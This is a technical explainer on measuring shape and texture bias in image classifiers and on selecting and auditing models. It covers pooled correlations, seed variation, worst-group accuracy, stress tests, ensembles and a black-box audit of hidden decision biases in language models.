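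A researcher who puts several architectures and training methods into one plot mixes two relations, the one within each architecture and the one between architectures. For groups of equal size,

pooled covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance of the group averages

The two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose a researcher trains three networks with an older architecture and three with a newer one, varying the augmentation within each group. The table gives the networks' shape biases and three invented sets of accuracies, each labelled with the effect of pooling on the correlation.

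| Network | Shape bias | Accuracy: reversed | Accuracy: hidden | Accuracy: created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, augmentation 1 | 20% | 73% | 73% | 71% |
| Older, augmentation 2 | 25% | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| Older, augmentation 3 | 30% | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| Newer, augmentation 1 | 30% | 85% | 77% | 83% |
| Newer, augmentation 2 | 35% | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| Newer, augmentation 3 | 40% | 79% | 71% | 83% |
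| **r within each architecture** | | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **r for all six networks** | | 0.48 | 0 | 0.75 |

In the "reversed" column, accuracy falls as shape bias rises within each architecture, and the average covariance within architectures is −10. The newer architecture is also 12 points more accurate and has a shape bias 10 points higher, which adds 30. This brings the pooled covariance to 20, so the pooled correlation is positive. In the "hidden" column, the newer architecture is only 4 points more accurate, which adds 10 and exactly cancels the −10 within architectures. In the "created" column, shape bias and accuracy are unrelated within each architecture, and the pooled correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two architectures.

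The real crop results show the same pattern. Across the six VGG16, ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet v2 networks, the pooled correlation between shape bias and accuracy is 0.41, even though centre crops raised shape bias and lowered accuracy in all three architectures. Adding the two AlexNet networks, which have high shape bias and low accuracy, changes the correlation to −0.46. The 16 architectures that showed a positive trend were all high-performing, and the trend might not have appeared in a collection that included older networks such as AlexNet.

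An engineer choosing an architecture needs the correlation across architectures, while one choosing an augmentation for ResNet-50 needs the correlation among ResNet-50 networks.

### Forty-eight networks with one architecture

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, kept the architecture fixed by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet without outside data. Of these, 15 came from a set of adversarial training runs, which use pictures with small changes calculated to fool the network. Another 12 used various augmentations, and 10 used modern training recipes. The rest included networks trained with contrastive methods such as SimCLR, and networks trained on stylised pictures, in which style transfer had replaced the original textures.

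Besides shape bias, the researchers measured two spectral biases and the critical band. The spectral biases are the shares of accuracy a network keeps when a filter leaves only a picture's coarse structure (low frequencies) or only its fine detail (high frequencies). The critical band is the range of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition, and it is narrower in people than in networks. The table shows the rank correlations across all 48 networks.

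| Bias | Relation to accuracy | Relation to other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | strongly negative | differs between adversarially trained and other networks |
| Low-frequency bias | no meaningful relation | positive for resistance to adversarial attack |
| High-frequency bias | positive | positive for corrupted and redrawn pictures, negative for adversarial attack |
| Width of critical band | negative | negative for corrupted pictures, positive for adversarial attack |
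| Centre of critical band | none | none |

Accuracy here is an average over three test sets of ordinary photographs. Some of these relations are more complicated than a simple correlation. The benefit of high-frequency bias levelled off once a network had a little of it, and adversarially trained networks accounted for part of the trend in the width of the critical band. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias explains how well a network performs across all the tests. The only regular pattern they saw for shape bias was that networks with more of it tended to be less accurate.

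Even this pattern may depend on the mix of training methods. From the published values for each network, we calculate a rank correlation of −0.99 between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy for the 15 networks in the adversarial training group. A stronger attack during training raises shape bias and lowers accuracy, so attack strength could produce this correlation without either one affecting the other. For the 12 networks trained with various augmentations, the correlation is only −0.15. Twelve networks are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction, but they clearly don't show the near-perfect ordering found in the adversarial training group.

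The two groups also differed on shifted data. Among adversarially trained networks, performance on every kind of test first rose with shape bias and then fell. The networks that did best on redrawn pictures (such as sketches, paintings and stylised photographs) and under adversarial attack had a shape bias of about 0.5. Among the other networks, shape bias correlated moderately and positively with accuracy on redrawn pictures but had no clear relation to the other tests. Shape is more useful on redrawn pictures because their textures differ from those in the training data.

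### Does shape bias make networks robust?

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that training on stylised pictures helped networks recognise corrupted ones, and argued from this that increasing shape bias improves robustness. But stylising changes pictures in many ways, so the improvement may not have come from shape bias.

In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues designed an augmentation that, according to Gavrikov and Keuper, raised shape bias without making networks more robust to corruptions such as noise and blur. The paper's results also suggest that stylisation can improve robustness independently of shape bias. Training on varied styles may make a network less sensitive to changes in a picture's surface, with a higher shape bias as a side effect.

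The networks that Gavrikov and Keuper collected provide further evidence. In the table, accuracy on corrupted pictures is an average over 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The last column gives accuracy under a weak adversarial attack.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | Corrupted pictures | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 0.17 | 80.3% | 50.0% | 39.9% |
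| Original recipe | 0.21 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 18.4% |
| PixMix augmentation, 180 epochs | 0.26 | 78.1% | 53.0% | 23.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix augmentation | 0.52 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 40.4% |
| Adversarial training, medium strength | 0.54 | 69.1% | 37.5% | 65.3% |
| Stylised pictures only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 12.3% |

The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix and the adversarially trained one have almost the same shape bias, but their accuracies on corrupted pictures differ by 22 points. PixMix improved accuracy on corrupted pictures by 12 points over the original recipe but raised shape bias by only 0.05. The network trained on stylised pictures alone has by far the highest shape bias, yet it is slightly less accurate than the original on corrupted pictures. Training on stylised and ordinary pictures together did better, with 46.9% accuracy. A high shape bias is therefore neither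 necessary nor sufficient for robustness to corruptions. These comparisons change much more than shape bias, however, so they don't rule out that it helps in some recipes.

### How a ratio can mislead

Because the shape-bias score depends only on the ratio of the two match rates, it rises whenever shape match grows by a larger factor than texture match. Both can grow at once, as they did when Hermann and colleagues trained Inception-ResNet v2 with centre crops instead of random crops:

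| | Random crops | Centre crops | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape match | 15.1% | 19.8% | × 1.31 |
| Texture match | 50.2% | 51.2% | × 1.02 |
| Shape bias | 23.1% | 27.9% | + 4.8 points |

The network named both shape and texture more often, though the last row alone could suggest that it had switched from texture to shape. If texture match had grown by the larger factor, shape bias would have fallen even though the network named shapes more often.

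The shape bias score can also rise while a network gets worse at recognising both shape and texture. Kim and colleagues studied quantisation, which stores a network's numbers less precisely. As they reduced the precision of ResNet networks from 32 bits to 2, accuracy fell and shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose, but the networks did worse when tested on each cue separately.

A correlation by itself between accuracy and shape bias cannot show whether more accurate networks use shape less, use texture more, or both.

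### Removing cues instead of setting them in conflict

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises other objections to the cue-conflict images. The texture in these images often includes colours and pieces of outline from its source. It also covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

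They also distinguish preference from reliance. A network may follow texture in a conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, even if it depends mainly on shape in ordinary pictures. To measure reliance, they disrupted one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained:

- They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, the overall outline.
- They used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel.
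- They smoothed surface detail with a filter that preserves strong edges to reduce texture.
- They converted pictures to greyscale to remove colour.

The test used 50 pictures from each of 16 categories. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures. EfficientNet is a convolutional network, and CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match pictures with text.

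| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than with less texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The modern training recipe made ResNet-50 less sensitive to the loss of every cue, especially local shape. But Gavrikov and Keuper's most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 0.13, used a recipe from the same family. A network can thus become more resistant to the loss of texture and still usually classify by texture when texture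 and shape conflict.

The comparison between local shape and texture is less certain than it appears in the table, because the changes were not equally strong. The researchers' image measurements show that the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the original shape information, while a filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture. Part of the larger loss from shuffling may therefore reflect the more severe change. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network in other ways. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without fully removing them and may introduce such artefacts.

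A ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 pictures with high confidence, so they may not represent ordinary photographs. But the finding extends to the rest of ImageNet. Averaged over all 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 kept 24% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted and 62% when texture was reduced, and it depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the classes.

ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A relation between shape bias and accuracy on ImageNet may therefore not hold for images of skin lesions or farmland, where other cues identify the classes.

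### Testing each cue separately

In 2026, Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the two cues in the cue-conflict images. Participants identified the shape in 78% of cases and the texture in 42%. In an earlier reanalysis of the original experiment, Hermann and colleagues found that people given instructions favouring texture had named it correctly in only 14.2% of cases, while guessing would give 6.25%. People's strong preference for shape is hard to interpret if they often can't recognise the texture.

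The usual scoring method is also a problem because it considers only 16 categories, while an ImageNet network classifies images into 1,000 classes. When Kim and colleagues compared networks using all 1,000 classes, the predictions matched the shape on about 4% of images and the texture on 21%. Restricting the predictions to the 16 categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Much of the shape bias in published scores therefore comes from answers that were not the network's top prediction.

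Kim and colleagues built a test from ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. To test shape, they drew an object's edges in white on black, and to test texture, they rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

The score for each cue depends on where the correct class ranks among all of a network's possible answers:

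sensitivity = average of 1 / rank

A network scores 1 for a picture if it ranks the correct class first, 0.5 if it ranks it second and 0.01 if it ranks it hundredth. Its sensitivity is the average score, so three pictures with these ranks give 1.51/3 = 0.50. The researchers calculate shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity separately, so one can rise without lowering the other.

In the test of 32 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, the more accurate networks were more sensitive to both shape and texture. The same was true among versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large vision models trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. These results suggest that improving accuracy need not mean favouring one cue over the other, since a better network can recognise both more often.

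These results don't show that greater sensitivity to either cue causes higher accuracy. A generally better network will probably recognise more edge drawings, texture patches and ordinary photographs, whichever cue it prefers. Kim and colleagues also chose classes for which one cue is especially informative, so the relation between sensitivity and accuracy may be weaker for other classes.

Kim and colleagues also reproduced Hermann and colleagues' finding that, on the old cue-conflict images, accuracy rose with shape bias across architectures but fell with it across training methods. On their new test, relative preference for shape rose with accuracy in both comparisons. They take this consistency as evidence that their test is more reliable. That argument is incomplete, because the two comparisons vary different things, and a sound measure could rise with accuracy in one and fall in the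 other.

They also validated the test by checking whether its results matched their expectations about training methods. They expected adversarial training to have no effect on the preference between shape and texture. The results of their test matched this expectation, while the cue-conflict test showed a large increase in shape bias. This difference favours the new test only if the expectation is right. They also expected shape bias to rise with augmentations designed to encourage shape use, but the cue-conflict test showed no significant increase (p = 0.18). That comparison included only three such networks, too few to show that the augmentations had no effect.

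### What only a conflict can show

Despite these problems, tests that remove or isolate cues cannot replace a conflict test. Suppose a network follows texture whenever it is visible and uses shape only when it is not. If shape alone is enough to identify the objects, removing the texture does not lower the network's accuracy. Testing each cue separately would give it high scores for both. Only a picture with conflicting cues would show that the network always follows texture when the two disagree. This preference is the quantity b in the two-cue model, and it determines what happens when a shift makes the preferred cue misleading.

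The standard images also have practical advantages. Geirhos and colleagues first considered simpler pictures, such as sketches, but these differed so much from photographs that ordinary networks did poorly on them. Images made with style transfer look more like natural ones. The scores are also fairly repeatable. When Hermann and colleagues tested publicly available versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, the shape biases were within 2 points of those the test's creators had reported for the same software. But with different software, AlexNet had scored 42.9% instead of 25.3%, so comparisons between studies need the same implementation.

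Hermann and colleagues built conflict images without style transfer by using Navon figures, which are large letters made of many copies of a small letter. A large H made of small Ts has the shape H and the texture T. Both cues come from the same alphabet and differ only in scale, so neither is harder to recognise in principle. When they trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small one, both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately, and AlexNet did so with less data and training. They concluded that the preference for texture comes mainly from training on ImageNet rather than from the architecture, which agrees with Burgert and colleagues' claim that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias.

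## Is accuracy enough to select or audit a model?

Accuracy is often enough to choose between training recipes if the model will be used on data like its training data. It is rarely enough to choose between finished runs of one recipe, because their scores differ mostly by chance. It also can't justify approving a model for use on different kinds of data.

| Decision | What accuracy can show | What it can't show |
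|---|---|---|
| Choosing a recipe | which recipe does better on familiar data, given several runs of each | which recipe's networks rely on the right features |
| Choosing one run of a recipe | whether a run has failed outright | which of the normal runs will cope best with new conditions |
| Approving a trained model | how often this model is right on data like the test set | how often it will be right elsewhere, or for a small group of people |

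### The case for accuracy

Accuracy is easy to measure because engineers usually already have held-out labelled examples. Measuring it also requires no theory about which features matter. A test for reliance on ink marks won't detect that a network relies on the ruler beside a lesion, but accuracy on familiar data reflects the effect of every feature, including those nobody thought to test.

Accuracy often ranks training recipes correctly, even on shifted data, as Miller and colleagues found for most of the shifts they studied. Choosing recipes by bias score alone could be much worse, because it would favour the ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures, which had just 60.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

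Accuracy can even reveal a failure that a stress test misses. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tried several ways to reduce its reliance on shortcuts such as word overlap. One method, deep feature reweighting, freezes the network and retrains only its last layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. With the method's original settings, three seeds gave very different results.

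| Seed | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Shortcut weights that changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 51.5% | 50.1% | 4 |
| 123 | 72.1% | 52.9% | 1 |
| 323 | 79.7% | 50.9% | 0 |

The three models score equally poorly on HANS, which tests for word overlap and similar shortcuts. Only ordinary accuracy shows that one has lost much of its ability to do the original task. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this loss to the method's L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and reversed some of the weights on shortcut features. Three seeds are too few to confirm this explanation. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%. Ravuru and Srivastava used a more stable penalty in their main experiments.

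Another method in the same study had the opposite problem. It trained BERT alongside a simple model that saw only the shortcuts, so that learning them would lower BERT's training loss less. Ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across three seeds. But on HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, the same three runs scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%, so an engineer needs both kinds of score.

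### Reseeding before comparing recipes

A comparison between two training recipes means little until engineers know how much one recipe's score changes with the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. Most of its comparisons of training data and schedules used single runs, made before the variation between seeds was known. When one recipe was later trained from three seeds, it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions.

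The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. They kept one result, a 6.9-point difference between recipes, because the estimate came from 15 separately trained models.

The paper gives a formula for the number of runs each recipe needs:

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds, detecting a difference of 6.3 points with 90% power at the 5% significance level takes about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40.

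Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ. Its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of runs needed to detect a 6.3-point difference could be from 3 to about 400. Engineers can use three seeds to tell that a comparison is unreliable, but not to work out how many runs would make it reliable.

The size of the seed's effect also depended on the measure. The low-scoring model did not answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may explain part of its low accuracy. The typical length of the models' written reasoning varied much less (132, 148 and 152 words), and all three reasoned in Greek. Engineers therefore need a separate estimate of σ for each score they compare.

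### Choosing a seed by its bias score

In 2017, Ritter and colleagues suggested that if changing the architecture or the training data is too difficult, an engineer can train several networks with different seeds and keep the one with the most suitable bias, or stop training at a suitable checkpoint. The method needs a set of conflict items and a reason to prefer one feature in the intended use, but it doesn't need labels for the training data. Ritter and colleagues did not test whether a network chosen this way performs better.

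The main danger is selecting on noise. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 15 networks will score about 1.74 standard deviations above the average. On new items of the same kind, it should keep only part of that lead:

expected lead on new items = reliability × lead on the selection items

On the laboratory triples (mean 0.628, standard deviation 0.049), the best of 15 networks should score about 0.713. The published figures aren't enough to determine the reliability, so the table shows three possible values.

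| Reliability of the bias score | Best network on the selection items | Same network on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.713 | 0.628 |
| 0.3 | 0.713 | 0.654 |
| 0.8 | 0.713 | 0.696 |

If the reliability is 0, the engineer gains nothing by choosing the model with the best score, although that score looks just as good. Selecting by accuracy has the same problem, and gained only 0.02 points in Jordan's split-half test. Selecting by bias is more promising when the models' real differences in bias are large, as they were among the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS.

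Choosing among checkpoints adds candidates, which makes the engineer more likely to pick one whose score is good by chance. Ritter and colleagues saw bias fluctuate within a run by up to three standard deviations. Some of that fluctuation may be real, and a saved checkpoint's bias is fixed, but the engineer still needs new test items to measure it. Even a reliable score covers only the two features in the test, so a network that ignores colour may still rely on the background.

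### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of test items where it does worst. Waterbirds, for example, has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. A network that relies on the background will do badly on land birds over water, even if such pictures are too rare to affect its overall accuracy much. To select a model this way, engineers need a group label for every validation item.

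The choice of score can change which recipe ranks first. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. For each of eight identities, such as a religion, Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mentioned it.

| Training of BERT | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 59.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 91.0% | 71.8% |

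Compared with ordinary training, reweighting lowers average accuracy by 1.6 points but raises worst-group accuracy by 12.9. The researchers created the training groups with automatic rules, and the result was close to the 70.1% that an earlier study had reached with hand-labelled groups. They still needed identity labels to measure worst-group accuracy.

Small groups make worst-group accuracy noisy. In MNLI, the worst group had only 87 sentence pairs, so one more correct answer raised its accuracy by 1.1 points. At an accuracy of 62%, random sampling alone gives a standard deviation of about 5 points. With RoBERTa, three methods tied for first at 77.01% because each averaged 67 correct answers out of 87.

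Taking the lowest of several noisy scores also makes a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, and each group has 100 test items. The lowest of the four scores will average about 76%. A model tested on more groups will usually have a lower minimum, even if it is equally accurate on all of them.

Worst-group accuracy can also hide a trade-off between types of error. One method in the CivilComments experiment was more accurate than simpler alternatives on non-toxic comments about all eight identities, but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight. Its average over the 16 groups was within 0.6 points of theirs. Its lower worst-group score reflected a shift from wrongly flagging non-toxic comments to missing toxic ones, and whether this is an improvement depends on which error does more harm.

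### Benchmarks that disagree

Engineers who lack group labels for their own problem may choose a training method from published benchmarks, but the best method can differ between benchmarks, and even between repeated comparisons on the same benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* examined published results in which deep feature reweighting had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. In the paper's own experiments, a different method, LISA, came first on Waterbirds.

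They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly. To measure how similar two benchmarks are, they compare an ordinary model with one trained to give small groups more weight:

K = log(probability that the reweighted model gives to the worst group's correct labels / probability that the ordinary model gives to them)

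A high K means reweighting helps a lot, which suggests the shortcut is a large part of the difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA (photographs of celebrities), 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The results on Waterbirds and NICO++ may therefore differ because a shortcut is the main problem only in Waterbirds. ImageNetBG, another benchmark, met none of the three requirements. Its groups had nearly equal accuracies, so it had no real worst group.

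The paper recommends calculating K for one's own data and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Compared with the usual practice of choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks, the gains and losses average out to only about 0.35 points. In addition, two of the eight datasets were Waterbirds and a near copy of it that the researchers had made, and each served as the closest benchmark for the other. Calculating K also requires group labels, so engineers without them can't use the procedure.

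### Stress tests

Designing a stress test requires some idea of what could go wrong, although software can now suggest possible problems. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface patterns in the MNLI training data and kept ten that predicted a label. They then had it rewrite sentences to remove each pattern while preserving the correct answer, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed.

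BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, with "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, was strongly associated with contradiction, but there was no clear sign that either model used it. The test had only 27 rewritten examples, so it could easily have missed a small effect. A reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites, half of them from CivilComments, and found that 94 kept the correct answer, so the edits themselves add a little error. The method also can't find features that no simple rule describes, such as a writer's style.

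A model can pass a stress test for the wrong reason. Erasing the shortcut features from RoBERTa's activations raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 94.9% on HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, but lowered it from above 97% to 59.0% on pairs where the shortcuts give the right answer. The altered model was also rejecting many correct pairs, and its total HANS score fell. A stress test therefore needs control items on which the suspected shortcut gives the right answer.

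### Ensembles

Engineers can average the predictions of several networks instead of choosing one. This requires no group labels or knowledge of the shortcut, but it multiplies the computation needed for training and use. Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. Suppose three networks vote on a two-class problem, and each follows a misleading background on 30% of the pictures, independently of the others. The majority follows it on 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of pictures. If each network follows the background on 70% of pictures, the majority does so on 78.4%, and the three together do worse than one network.

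Hidayat's bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), found a similar pattern on artificial images. Each image showed a handwritten digit on a background photograph. During training, each digit had its own set of backgrounds, and the test images paired each set with a different digit. More backgrounds per digit made it harder to learn the shortcut of identifying digits by their backgrounds.

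| Backgrounds per digit | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |

Single networks scored above 91% with 32 or more backgrounds, which left little room for an ensemble to improve accuracy. With eight backgrounds, the ensemble reduced the share of answers that matched the background's digit from 26.9% to 16.3%. If the reassignment was random, about one digit in ten would keep its own backgrounds by chance, so even a network that ignored backgrounds would match the background's digit about 10% of the time. The ensemble would then have removed more than half of the excess over that 10%.

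These gains depended on the training objective. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the largest gain was only 5.3 points. In another comparison, one larger network scored 25.4 points higher than two smaller ones with about the same total number of weights, although Hidayat had excluded some unsuccessful runs. Shah and colleagues found that an ensemble can't use a feature that none of its members learned. An ensemble has its own feature bias, so it needs the same tests as a single network.

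### A worked protocol

Suppose an engineer at the first clinic needs a skin-lesion classifier for the second clinic, where surgeons draw ink marks at random. The engineer can choose between two recipes, V and W. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Before training, the engineer sets two limits. The chosen recipe may be at most 0.5 points less accurate than the other one, and the final network may follow the ink marks on at most 25% of conflict pictures. The engineer then prepares three sets of test pictures:

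- 10,000 ordinary photographs from the first clinic.
- 1,000 conflict pictures, with ink marks added to harmless lesions and removed from malignant ones. Half are for selection and half for confirmation, and no patient appears in both halves.
- 400 labelled photographs from the second clinic.

A pilot suggests that ink-following has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. To detect a difference of 7.5 points between recipes, the engineer needs 2 × (3.24 × 5/7.5)² = 9.3 runs per recipe, which rounds up to ten. With three runs per recipe, the engineer could detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

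| Average of ten runs | Recipe V | Recipe W | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the first clinic | 94.3% | 94.0% | 0.3 points (0.16 to 0.44) |
| Ink-following | 38% | 26% | 12 points (7.3 to 16.7) |

Recipe V is slightly more accurate, but even the upper end of the interval for the difference is within the tolerance, so the engineer chooses recipe W. The intervals account for variation from the choice of seeds but not from the choice of test pictures.

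Next, the engineer rejects any run of recipe W with unusually low accuracy and keeps the one that follows the ink marks least on the selection pictures. The size of the selection set matters here. If coin-flip noise is the only measurement error, we would expect these results for the best of ten runs:

| Selection pictures | Ink-following on the selection pictures | Ink-following on new pictures |
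|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 18.3% | 19.5% |

The smaller set produces a better winning score but a worse network. The engineer therefore needs the confirmation set, and should test only the chosen network on it. Suppose that network follows the ink marks on 98 of the 500 confirmation pictures. That is 19.6%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 23%, so the network meets the 25% limit. If it had failed, the engineer would have needed new pictures to test the other runs, because trying them on the same pictures until one passed would have brought back the selection problem.

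The last check is accuracy at the second clinic. The two-cue model predicts 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80.4% = 87.7%. Measured accuracy on 400 photographs should usually be within about 3 points of that. If the network's accuracy were only 80%, ink marks alone would not explain the drop, and the engineer would have to look for another difference between the clinics.

The engineer's report should give:

- the number of runs of each recipe, including any that failed
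- the average and standard deviation of every score across runs
- the limits set before training and the rule for choosing a run
- the chosen network's scores on the selection and confirmation pictures
- its accuracy for each patient group, with the number of pictures in each
- its answer to every test picture, so that others can estimate the noise

### Models trained only once

Training a large language model from scratch costs so much that there may be only one run to examine. From a single run, nobody can tell whether another seed would have produced a different bias, or whether a change in the recipe caused an improvement. Researchers have repeatedly pretrained much smaller models, such as the Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, but those results are only a rough guide to larger ones. Developers can still repeat fine-tuning, which is cheaper, as the Greek study did, but this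 doesn't show how much results vary between pretraining runs.

Approving a model is easier in one respect, because an auditor can directly test the model that people will use, without knowing how other seeds would have turned out. A retrained version needs its own audit, since the results may not carry over.

Accuracy may not even be available for such an audit, since there is often no agreed right answer to a question such as which job applicants to interview. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed a test that needs neither correct answers nor access to a model's weights. It works as follows:

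1. A language model reads 30 sample inputs and suggests attributes that might affect a decision, such as an applicant's gender.
2. It writes two versions of many inputs, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under audit makes a yes-or-no decision on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. A statistical test checks whether decisions change more often in one direction than in the other.
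5. The procedure discards attributes that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

For step 4, let n₊ be the number of cases in which the model accepts only the first version, and n₋ the number in which it accepts only the second. If the attribute has no systematic effect, the two should be about equal. The test statistic is approximately

z = (n₊ − n₋) / √(n₊ + n₋)

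In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, with a p-value of about one in a million. We estimate from these figures that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed, so reading its reasoning would usually not have revealed the effect.

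Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. In hiring, five of the seven favoured women without saying so. The researchers also found effects they had not specified in advance, including a preference for Spanish speakers in one model's hiring decisions and for formal writing in two models' loan decisions. Most effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. They use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, so someone still has to judge whether each effect is unfair.

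To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to secretly favour or disfavour certain attributes. The test detected 34 of 40 such biases, all in the right direction. It can miss biases because it examines only the attributes that the first language model suggests and uses a strict significance threshold. In five audits of one model, each with a different seed, the test found a gender bias every time but a preference for English proficiency only four times. The seeds changed the audit's random choices, not the model's training.

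Step 5 suits the researchers' aim of finding biases that a model doesn't mention. An auditor concerned with the decisions themselves should keep the attributes this step discards, because a stated bias can affect an applicant as much as a hidden one. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, had few hidden biases partly because it often mentioned applicants' demographics.

An audit that finds no failures can still miss rare ones. If a particular failure never occurs in n independent tests, the 95% confidence interval for its rate extends to about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% on inputs like those tested, and the tests put no limit on the rate for other kinds of input.
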